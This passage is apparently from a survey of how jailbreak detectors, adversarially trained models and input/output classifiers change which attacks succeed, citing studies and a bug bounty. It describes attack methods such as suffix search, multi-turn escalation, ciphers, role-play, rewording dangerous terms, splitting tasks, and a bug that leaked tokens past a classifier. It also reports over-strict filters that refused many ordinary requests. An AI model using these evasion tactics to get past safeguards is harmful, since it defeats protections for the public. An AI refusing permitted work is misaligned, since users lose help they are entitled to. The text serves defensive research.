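Having people label each week's traffic would keep a detector current but would cost far too much. Piet and colleagues tried using human labels for only the first month's prompts. They trained a detector on those prompts and used it to label every prompt that arrived the following week. They then added the newly labelled prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct, and trained a new detector to label the next week's prompts.

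When retrained weekly in this way, the detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels gave the same figure.

A detector can improve by training on its own labels because new jailbreaks usually share something with old ones. For example, a prompt might combine a familiar opening with an unfamiliar claim about a secret mode. The detector recognises the opening and labels the whole prompt a jailbreak, and retraining then links the secret-mode claim to that label. The retrained detector can then catch a later prompt that keeps the claim but drops the opening. But if a jailbreak resembles nothing before it, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

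Change must therefore be gradual compared with what the detector already knows and how often it retrains. The team weakened both conditions by starting with only one week of human labels and retraining less often. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Retraining interval | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
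| Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

With monthly retraining, self-labelling had almost no benefit left. To save money on training, the team also tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about. Starting from a full month of labels, this detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. The prompts a detector is least sure about are also the ones it is most likely to mislabel.

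Malware researchers face the same problem. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) proposes that people label a few well-chosen samples at each update before the detector labels the rest, so that early errors are less likely to spread.

### Testing a template with other payloads

Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring, to catch jailbreaks unlike any in the training data by checking what a prompt does. If a toxicity filter rates the main model's answer as harmful, a language model splits the user's prompt into template and payload, which it does correctly 95% of the time. The system then puts ten other harmful requests into the template, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral 7B. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the template a jailbreak. It counts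 kinds of harm because a model sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one, which would produce ten harmful replies of the same kind.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% of attempts at the same rate, so monitoring was weaker on familiar jailbreaks. Monitoring also makes different mistakes. It misses prompts that work for only one request and templates so long that they leave Mistral little room to reply, and it wrongly flags some plain harmful requests that Mistral would have answered without a jailbreak.

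The results reversed on attacks from outside the dataset, which the team generated with GCG, the suffix search, and AutoDAN, another automated method. Monitoring caught 79% of the GCG prompts that drew harmful answers and 51% of the AutoDAN ones, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Ten months of retraining on handwritten jailbreaks did little to help the detector recognise these automated attacks.

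A provider could monitor for new attacks and have analysts add them to the detector's training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes another kind of monitoring, which would detect changes in the overall mix of incoming attacks and warn the provider that the filter may need recalibrating.

### Drift in prompts that ignored the filter

Piet's team included only single-turn, human-written, universal jailbreaks, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. This was true of the data, since the detector did not yet exist when people wrote these prompts in 2023 to get past ChatGPT and its competitors. The study shows that shared prompts drift and that a filter can follow them, but it does not test what happens when people write prompts to beat that filter.

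In malware detection, at least, keeping up with ordinary change and resisting deliberate evasion are largely separate problems. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports a three-year evaluation in which retraining on recent samples did the most to keep a detector accurate as ordinary malware changed. Programs altered to evade the detector still scored at least 88.5% on a time-averaged measure of success. Training on such programs cut their success to nearly zero but did little to help the detector keep up with changes in ordinary malware. Jailbreak filters may behave differently, but a 99.7% catch rate on prompts that weren't written to evade the filter is weak evidence of how well it would catch prompts that were.

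### Learning from a single example

Self-labelling waits for new jailbreaks to resemble old ones. A provider that has confirmed a new attack can respond more directly, by manufacturing training data from it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach. (This Peng is not the lead author of the 2024 review of jailbreaks.) They used six attacks:

- PAIR, the automatic rewriting method
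- ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a task such as completing a table
- Skeleton Key, which asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing
- many-example prompts
- Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack
- ciphers

The defender sees a few successful examples of each attack. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations per attack using other harmful requests, a step the team calls proliferation. The best of the five defences fine-tuned an input classifier on these imitations and harmless prompts. With just one real example of each attack, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered versions, averaged over three target models. The team set the classifier's threshold so it would refuse about as often as before.

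The altered versions come closest to showing whether an update covers a whole family of jailbreaks or only its known members. In one, Morse code replaced the ciphers that the classifier had trained on. In another, the ReNeLLM task was to complete a paragraph instead of a table or a program. A simpler defence that searched for text patterns also did well on prompts of the original kind, but it lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered ones than the fine-tuned classifier did, so the classifier must have learned something broader than wording.

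Proliferation accounts for much of this. Across both sets of tests, attacks on the fine-tuned classifier succeeded 12% of the time on average when it was trained without imitations, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained with the full number. Even 1.3% may be enough for a patient attacker, since 50 independent attempts would give a 48% chance of at least one success.

The classifier had been given an example of each of the six strategies in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a new one. The researchers also chose the alterations themselves, and they warn that attackers who knew about the method might design new strategies to get around it.

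### Fast updates at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted rapid response as policy in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a goal of strengthening the classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of retraining that used about 16,000 prompts from people the company had invited to attack an earlier system. Anthropic split the prompts by date, trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying a new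 version could take days.

Testing on later prompts is more realistic than testing on invented variants, because the later prompts are what people tried next. However, those people were attacking the old system, not the retrained classifier. Some of them may also have written prompts in both halves of the data, in which case the test partly measures how well the classifier recognises the habits of people whose earlier prompts it was trained on.

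Anthropic allowed one to ten days for adjusting existing classifiers, but weeks to months for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness and need a new kind of defence. Under the severity scale it drafted in 2026, a jailbreak's rating can go up if no near-term fix exists. Anthropic also forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which implies that new jailbreaks would keep appearing but would not work for long.

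In the Fable 5 case in June 2026, a new classifier was ready within 18 days of the US government's order restricting the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

### Do updates remove families or variants?

The most detailed record of repeated updates comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a filter for language models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six successive updates to the filter between April and June 2026. In each round, staff confirm that something is getting past the filter and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless, and the system retrains the filter. A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40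 to 90 hours.

Three of the updates dealt with jailbreak techniques and the other three with harmful topics that the filter had not covered. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a filter misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts.

| Version of the filter | Classical Chinese rewriting | Role-play | Mathematical symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 84 | 58 |
| After update on classical Chinese | 97 | 87 | 57 |
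| After three updates on harmful topics | 95 | 87 | 67 |
| After update on role-play | 96 | 98 | 69 |
| After update on mathematical symbols | 96 | 98 | 97 |

Training the filter to recognise requests in classical Chinese did not help it recognise requests disguised as mathematics, though both are forms of obfuscation. The score for mathematical disguises stayed below 70 until the filter trained on examples of them. That update also raised the score on LogicBreak, a published attack of the same type that the filter had never trained on, from 77 to 92. An update therefore seems to help against other attacks of the same type, but not against all obfuscation. The filter also kept its earlier gains, because each new version trains on the data from all earlier rounds.

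For role-play, the update mainly reduced false positives. The original filter already caught 97% of harmful role-play, but it also blocked 67% of harmless role-play. The updated filter caught about the same share of attacks and blocked under 2% of harmless role-play. It could tell the two apart because the harmless half of its training data included innocent requests rewritten in the same style as the attacks. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard for GPT-3.5 did not make this distinction.

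Filters also learn to catch some techniques faster than others. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) updated a very small filter one prompt at a time on ten kinds of attack. It reached its best performance against template attacks such as AIM after two updates. It took longer to learn Base64 and translation into Zulu, and its performance against them often levelled off lower. When the team updated one filter on all ten kinds in sequence, stopping each round once the filter seemed good enough, it caught 86% of Base64 prompts, 92% of Zulu prompts and all of the other eight kinds. When trained on every available example, it caught every attack prompt. But the team measured false alarms only on ordinary-language prompts, so a filter that blocked everything in Zulu would have scored just as well.

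Over two months, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the remaining one, an attack in a language with few speakers online, and staff took over. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the models that write the training data, which are weak in such languages. Peng's team had a related problem with ciphers, as the imitations were sometimes garbled. A defender that relies on language models for its examples will be slowest against the disguises those models write badly.

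Retraining also requires new examples, which Sangfor gets from customers, its own testers, recent papers and security forums. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for new jailbreak research on a schedule its operator sets, such as weekly, and turns each paper into a description of an attack strategy. The filter also learns from its own decisions. It could pick up a published technique within days. If people kept a technique to themselves, a person or system would have to recognise it in traffic before the filter could learn it.

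## Which attacks did adversarial training weaken, and which did it leave?

Developers can retrain a filter to catch a new jailbreak within hours, but this leaves the main model unchanged. If a request gets past the filter, only the model's own tendency to refuse can stop it. Developers try to strengthen this tendency with adversarial training, training the model on attacks so that it refuses them and, they hope, similar ones. Researchers first developed the method to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers.

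### A search inside the training

The method alternates between two steps. An attacker searches for the version of a harmful request that the current model is most likely to answer, and the developer then updates the model so that it refuses that version. In symbols:

min_θ E[ max_{a ∈ A} L(θ, a(x), y) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is the refusal the developer wants, and θ is the model's weights, which training adjusts. A is the set of attacks the attacker's search can reach, and a is one of them. L is the loss, which grows as the refusal becomes less likely. The inner maximum is the search, E averages over requests, and the outer minimum is the update to the model. The choice of A matters most, because nothing in the formula rewards the model for resisting attacks outside A.

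The version of adversarial training that takes the least compute uses a fixed list of prompts that people have already written. Meta trained Llama 2 on several rounds of attacks by human testers. This version involves hardly any search for new attacks, so the list doesn't adjust as the model changes.

A program can instead generate fresh attacks on the current model throughout training, but this takes a lot of computation. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the suffix search GCG took about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one attack on a small model.

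The search can also bypass text by directly altering activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt. No user could type such an attack, but the hope is that a model that refuses despite these changes will also refuse unfamiliar prompts that push its activations in a similar direction.

### R2D2: training on optimised suffixes

HarmBench introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, and used it to test a new adversarial training method called R2D2. To save time, R2D2 kept a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it took eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and updated the model on the results. One part of the loss made the harmful answer less likely, another made a refusal more likely, and a third, based on ordinary conversations, was meant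 to keep the model useful.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on 200 self-contained requests. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison for R2D2 because the two share a base model and most of their training code. However, Zephyr's developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 91% | 0% | 35% |
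| Human-written templates | 83% | 5% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (evolves handwritten prompts) | 98% | 11% | 1% |
| PAIR (automatic rewriting) | 70% | 58% | 8% |
| TAP (automatic rewriting) | 83% | 77% | 6% |

R2D2 stopped the attack it was trained on and nearly all handwritten templates, which it had not seen in training. The drop for templates may be largely because R2D2 had learned to refuse, whereas Zephyr, the model it was compared with, hardly refused anything. R2D2 gained little protection against methods that reword the request. It complied with 1% of plain requests, but with 77% of the same requests after TAP had reworded them.

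R2D2 was vulnerable to TAP mostly because it handled fluent, reworded requests poorly, whether or not the attacker had adapted them to it. TAP adapts its prompts to the target, which may have helped, but the TAP prompts that Mazeika and colleagues prepared against GPT-4 still succeeded 67% of the time on R2D2.

Llama 2 showed nearly the opposite pattern. Its developers had trained it on human-written attacks, and it resisted readable attacks well, but GCG succeeded a third of the time. Each model was strongest against attacks like those in its training, but the two differ in too many other ways to show that the training was the cause. In the same benchmark, GPT-3.5's November 2023 update also had an uneven effect, cutting the success rate of human-written templates from 25% to 3% but PAIR's only from 47% to 35%.

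One explanation is that R2D2 learned only to refuse plain harmful requests and anything with gibberish at the end. This would work as well against the training attacks as learning to recognise a harmful request whatever surrounds it, but it wouldn't stop a request that TAP has rewritten as an innocent-looking task. There is some evidence for this explanation. When harmful requests came with a supporting document, R2D2 answered 48% of them without any jailbreak.

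Wei and colleagues' account of why safety training fails supports the same expectation. Training on suffixes teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in one unusual form, which reduces mismatched generalisation for that form. It does less to address competing objectives, because a fluent rewrite gives the model a new reason to help. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

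### Altering what happens inside the model

People can ask for a bomb recipe in many ways, but the answers have a lot in common. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore offered an alternative to adversarial training that requires no search for attacks, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They recorded the original model's activations on examples of harmful answers, then trained a copy of the model so that its activations on those examples pointed in an unrelated direction.

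Training reduced the cosine similarity between the model's old and new activations on harmful text. This measure is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A second term kept activations on harmless text close to the originals. If a jailbreak gets a model trained this way to begin a harmful answer, the model tends to break off or produce nonsense.

The table compares three models derived from Mistral 7B on harmful requests from HarmBench.

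| Attack | Standard model | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 17% | 5% |
| Human-written templates | 77% | 14% | 7% |
| Translation into other languages | 34% | 5% | 7% |
| GCG suffix | 89% | 8% | 11% |
| PAIR | 70% | 60% | 23% |
| TAP prompts prepared on another model | 86% | 69% | 18% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95% | 47% | 5% |

The circuit-breaker training included none of these attacks, yet all became much less successful. R2D2 still resisted GCG, the attack it was trained against, and translation slightly better. But it lost more general ability, scoring 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, compared with 7.5 for the model with circuit breakers and 7.6 for the standard model.

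Latent adversarial training keeps the attacker's search but moves it inside the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, treat a model as two functions: f turns the prompt x into activations, and g turns activations into an answer. The attacker adds a change δ to the activations, within a size limit, and chooses it to make a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

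min_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The developer then holds δ fixed and updates the weights so that the model gives the refusal y anyway:

min_θ L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

For the latent version of refusal training, the team changed activations at four depths in the network and made similar changes to the numerical form of the input. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training reduced the success rate of attacks that write the start of the reply from 49% to 14%, and the latent version reduced it to 7%. The success rate of many-example prompts combined with GCG fell from 17% to 3% with ordinary training and to zero with the latent version. PAIR's success rate rose from 9% to 14% with ordinary training but fell to 3% with the latent version. The team warns that its automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

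On Llama 2, the latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times less computation. Its training included no jailbreak prompts, so every attack in the test was new to the model. The result is therefore some of the best evidence that adversarial training can generalise across attack families.

Still, scores on a fixed list of attacks are generally a poor guide to how strong a defence is. Researchers who designed attacks for particular defences have broken most of the defences they tested, including many with reported attack success rates near zero.

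### People who could send more than one message

Almost all the tests so far put the whole attack in one message. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a Scale AI test in which experienced human testers tried to break the newer defences on 240 HarmBench requests, chatting with each model for up to 30 minutes per request. Up to three people attempted each request, and a success had to pass both a human reviewer and an automatic check. The automated attacks also had an advantage, because the team counted a request as broken if any of six methods worked.

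| Defence on Llama 3 8B | Any of six automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8% | 52% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 75% |
| DeRTa (trains the model to refuse partway through an answer) | 68% | 88% |

People also succeeded on 70% of requests against Cygnet, a closed model that combines circuit breakers with related methods. Zou's team had reported that every automated attack using ordinary text failed against Cygnet. A successful attack took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

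Automated tests did not rank the defences reliably. Cygnet did better than plain circuit breakers in those tests, but human attackers broke it more often. The comparison excluded defences trained against one particular attack, so it did not include R2D2.

The number of messages may not explain the whole gap, although 92% of the successful attacks used more than one. Unlike search programs, people can notice why an attempt failed and think of an unrelated approach, and in this study they could also adjust how random the model's answers were. Li and colleagues caution against a one-to-one comparison and suggest limiting people to a single message as a future test. They also did not have people attack the undefended Llama 3, so the results don't show how much each defence helped against human attackers.

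The testers' comments suggest how people adapt to a defence. Circuit breakers reacted strongly to certain terms, so several testers began replacing or redefining words. One tester had often used an inversion trick on Cygnet, found that the model with latent adversarial training was almost immune to it, and switched to asking the model to answer in a particular tone. Others found that once a model had refused, it kept refusing, so they approached the subject more gradually. These are anecdotes from an optional survey, but they describe selection pressure on a small scale, in which each defence made some tactics less useful and the same people moved to others.

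Safety training's focus on single turns probably explains part of the weakness to gradual attacks, but these attacks are also hard to train against. If no single message is harmful, the model should usually answer each one, and the developer has to decide at which point the conversation as a whole calls for a refusal.

### MAGIC: an attacker that learns too

Later work replaced the fixed search program with a second language model that learns to attack. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) first taught an attacker model 20 ways to rewrite a request, each with an explanation of the reasoning behind it. They then trained the defender and the attacker in turn, keeping one fixed while the other practised against it. The defender was rewarded for safe answers and for refusing only harmful requests. During training, the attacker began to combine methods, such as role-play with translation.

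The team proves that the model would be perfectly safe if the game reached the equilibrium they define. At that equilibrium, the defender gives the best available reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The proof assumes that a safe refusal is always available, so the best reply is never unsafe. But nobody can compute this equilibrium for a real language model. In practice the defender learns only from the attacks that the attacker finds, which is the same problem as with the set A.

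The results for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, show which attacks the training weakened, and by how much. The last column gives the fall as a share of the original rate.

| Attack | Before | After MAGIC | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, a fixed set of single-turn jailbreaks | 36.5% | 2.3% | 94% |
| GCG suffix | 43.9% | 11.3% | 74% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 44% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 43% |
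| AutoDAN-Turbo, a later version of AutoDAN | 75.0% | 54.7% | 27% |
| X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, per prompt | 50.7% | 43.0% | 15% |
| X-Teaming, at least one of ten strategies succeeds | 94.9% | 85.4% | 10% |

The gap between 2.3% on single-turn prompts and 85.4% under multi-turn attack comes partly from how successes are counted. In the multi-turn figure, a request counts as broken if any of ten strategies works. Ten independent attempts with a 2.3% chance each would produce at least one success 21% of the time. But the gap remains when each prompt is counted separately, because the multi-turn rate then fell by only 15%.

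The rows in between suggest that an attack's ability to adapt matters as well as the number of messages. MAGIC reduced the success of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which adapt to the model they attack, by only a quarter to a half. X-Teaming also adapts, since it plans its attack as the conversation proceeds, whereas the prompts in WildGuardTest are fixed. The apparent weakness to long conversations may therefore be partly a weakness to any attacker who responds to refusals.

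The 2.3% is also probably too low, because Qwen3Guard, the filter model that scored the WildGuardTest answers, had supplied the rewards during training. When Qwen3Guard scored answers to plain HarmBench requests, the trained model's compliance rate was 2%. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, it was 13%, although the two tests had agreed closely on the untrained model.

The learning attacker also did not make the model harder to jailbreak in every comparison. Wen's team trained another version on plain harmful requests, without any attacker. On WildJailbreak, another set of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 13% of the time on this version and 20% on the full MAGIC model. However, the simpler version answered only 50% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the MAGIC model answered 97%. The simpler version apparently refused many prompts because of how they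 looked, much as GPT-3.5 refused to add 1 and 1 inside an old template. In this test, the learning attacker mainly helped the defender tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the same style.

A learning attacker can also become repetitive. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train whole populations of attackers and defenders. They warn that a single pair tends to settle on one strategy, after which neither side learns much.

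### Which attacks make good training data?

In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer with a limited budget should train on the attacks that succeed most often. They measured how often each of ten categories of attack succeeded on an undefended Llama 3 8B. They then built a defence from each category alone and measured how safe it made the model on other attack prompts.

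The attacks' rankings by success rate and by usefulness to the defender barely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.215, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Optimised suffixes succeeded most often, at 62%, but ranked seventh in usefulness. Role-play never succeeded on the undefended model but ranked second in usefulness. Prompts that forbid the usual refusal phrases ranked second in success and first in usefulness.

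The study doesn't establish why role-play examples were so useful. Perhaps suffixes resemble few other attacks, while role-play examples show the model how a harmful request can be embedded in readable text, as it is in many attack families. That would fit R2D2's strength against suffixes and its weakness against fluent rewrites.

But this ranking comes from a defence that placed examples of attacks in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged, which is not adversarial training in the usual sense. The differences were also small, with role-play scoring 0.89 and suffixes 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only ten categories, a correlation of 0.215 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

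Zhou and colleagues also looked at combinations of attacks, because two attacks that expose the same weakness add little to each other. To credit each attack fairly, they used the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average improvement in the defence from adding that attack, taken over every order in which a defender could add the attacks.

Even a good ranking of individual attacks may not identify the best set to train on. On another small model, Ministral 3 8B, the team scored defences mainly on resistance to jailbreaks and partly on willingness to answer harmless requests. Training on the two most successful attacks scored 0.57, slightly below the 0.62 average of five random pairs, while a pair chosen by testing combinations scored 0.85. With four attacks, training on the most successful ones scored 0.86, compared with 0.53 for random sets and 0.94 for the set chosen by testing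 combinations. Attack success is therefore some guide to what a developer should train on, but it is unreliable when the set is small.

### Commercial models

Companies rarely disclose which attacks they train on, so outsiders can seldom attribute a commercial model's robustness to adversarial training in particular. Providers have also changed how they train models to handle suspicious requests. Since late 2024, OpenAI has trained its reasoning models to work through the company's written safety rules before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. It introduced "safe-completion" with GPT-5 in August 2025, which trains the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal.

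GPT-5 scored about the same as two earlier OpenAI models on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Several groups of researchers soon reported jailbreaking GPT-5.

In their own reports on 2026 models, companies describe more progress on some tests than on others. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and human red teaming, including cases where the danger emerges from the context rather than from an explicit request. Testing such cases comes closer to testing gradual attacks than a test of single prompts would.

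Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, though it performed similarly to its predecessor overall. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 usually answered single harmful requests harmlessly and behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but Anthropic found that it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Safety instructions in the system prompt, which require no retraining, improved Opus 5's results on both kinds of test.

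Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that the gap between single-turn and multi-turn attacks persists in commercial models. It ran 2,006 single-turn prompts on each of 15 closed models, and 1,456 multi-turn conversations in total. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time with one message and 11% with several. On GPT-5.4, the figures were 3% and 25%. These rates are far below those for the small research models of 2024, but the attacks and judges differed, so the numbers don't measure progress directly.

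Some of the difference between commercial models comes from settings rather than training. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by 45 percentage points. Extra reasoning may help a model detect where a conversation is heading, but this result comes from one model. Within each family of attack strategies, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 80 to 89 percentage points.

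## How did input and output classifiers change which attacks worked?

Adversarially trained models remained vulnerable to attackers who found a new way to get harmful answers from them. An output classifier could block those answers because it checks only the answer, however the attacker obtained it.

The filters available in 2023 had little effect. The team that had collected shared jailbreaks that year also tested three external filters with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation service, which scored the answers, lowered the popular prompts' average success rate from 68.5% to 59.4%. A model from the company Together, which read both questions and answers, lowered it by 3 percentage points, and Nvidia's NeMo-Guardrails, which checked questions, lowered it by 2.

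The moderation service did better against the most successful prompt for each topic. It cut the success rate by 83 percentage points for questions about health but by only 19 for questions about malicious software, where blocking answers mattered more. The service looked for categories such as hate, harassment and violence, and some popular jailbreaks told the chatbot to swear in every sentence. It was therefore probably reacting to the tone of the answers, which can be inoffensive even when they contain working malicious code.

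*MasterKey* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that existing jailbreaks worked on OpenAI's chatbots but seldom on Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat. Both Bard and Bing Chat appeared to check for forbidden keywords while generating text.

### What an output filter can't catch in principle

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (July 2023) that even a much better classifier would fail to stop some attacks. They started from the principle that a text forbidden for its meaning must also be forbidden in encrypted form if the reader can decrypt it.

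Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to n tokens long, and P the set that the filter permits. Suppose P contains some texts but not all. There is then a code g that turns some forbidden text y into a permitted text g(y), and a model that follows instructions well enough can apply g to its answer. A filter that receives g(y) can't tell whether the model wrote something innocent or encoded something forbidden. If the user might know the code, the principle requires the filter to block g(y), which contradicts the assumption that g(y) is permitted. So a filter that obeys the principle must permit nothing or everything:

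P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

This worst-case result assumes that the model can apply any encoding without mistakes and that the filter has no information about which encoding the user has in mind. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that language models often make mistakes on such tasks, although tools such as a code interpreter help. The proof also doesn't cover input filters, which can check the message that sets up the encoding. The researchers make a different argument about those filters, based on a theorem that no algorithm can determine in general what a program will do. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

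Glukhov's team also gave an example that needs no code, in which a user asks for harmless components in separate conversations and combines them outside the model. In a reconstruction attack, the model combines them. The team concluded that providers should treat misuse as a security problem and also control access and monitor users.

If this argument is right, a good output filter should stop attacks that only persuade the model to answer, but attacks that disguise the answer or split it up should still work.

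### Rules, synthetic examples and two classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, were a more serious attempt at such a filter. They cover one subject at a time. Developers first write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of school chemistry and common medicines. It also permits harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as how to forge an identity document, because they are outside this classifier's task.

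A model without refusal training then writes requests and answers on all these topics, and another model discards any accidental refusals. To vary the examples, the developers translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. For their first prototype, they also had a model write new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.

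Adding examples of permitted topics improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40% in one experiment. The developers set each classifier's threshold by limiting how many harmless requests it may block, so a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry more reliably can be stricter with everything else.

The input classifier is a language model that reads the conversation and predicts a one-word verdict. The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge answers that are still incomplete. Each training answer consists of tokens t₁ to t_T and has a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. After each token T′, the classifier estimates the probability p that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

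L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σ L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_T′)),

where the sum runs over every position T′ from 1 to T. L_BCE grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label, so the classifier learns to recognise how harmful answers begin. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. As training proceeds, the estimate at each token gradually gives way to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the filter works in use, since it can't resume an answer after cutting it off.

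Personas, claims of authority, long runs of invented examples and optimised suffixes help get an answer from the main model, but they don't disguise it. Sharma and colleagues therefore expected the output classifier to stop many universal jailbreaks, including many-example prompts and GCG suffixes.

The classifiers dealt with private codes by blocking them. The input classifier has instructions to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the message says, and any conversation it can't understand at all. It therefore doesn't have to decode a message to block it, which avoids part of the problem that Glukhov's team identified. However, it may also flag a harmless cipher puzzle as an attack.

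### A bounty on the prototype

Anthropic first tested the approach in a bug bounty, using a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It invited 405 people, and 183 actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent over 3,000 hours on the task, with a central estimate of 4,720, based partly on self-reported hours.

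Nobody found a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without refusal training. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions, but none met it on all ten. When answers had to match that model's level of detail, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports.

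One reported jailbreak seemed at first to get every question answered. The cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. An attacker who finds such an error can get past the system without fooling either classifier.

The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks for a while, but not yet that they could do so without refusing too many ordinary requests.

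Participants tried almost every family of jailbreak. In a survey, they mentioned role-play, DAN-style templates, prompts with a few worked examples, encodings, text hidden in images, gradual escalation over several messages, and splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. Some used other language models to help.

The attacks that scored well were much less varied. In most of the reports, participants reworded the question, replacing dangerous terms with milder or vaguer ones. Some also drew out very long answers, which earned points by touching on many of the topics in the grading scheme. No successful attack used many-example prompts or "God-Mode", a shared template said to unlock a model. Both methods work on models without classifiers, but they leave the harmful purpose of the request in plain view.

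The classifiers appear to have selected for the attacks that survived, but those attacks were somewhat less useful. A vaguer question tends to get a vaguer answer, and when Sharma's team read high-scoring answers, they found that many lacked the details needed to carry out the task. They concluded that participants had mainly exploited the grading, which suggests that prize rules, as well as defences, can influence which attacks people use.

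The team also replayed a random tenth of the bounty prompts on different versions of the system:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

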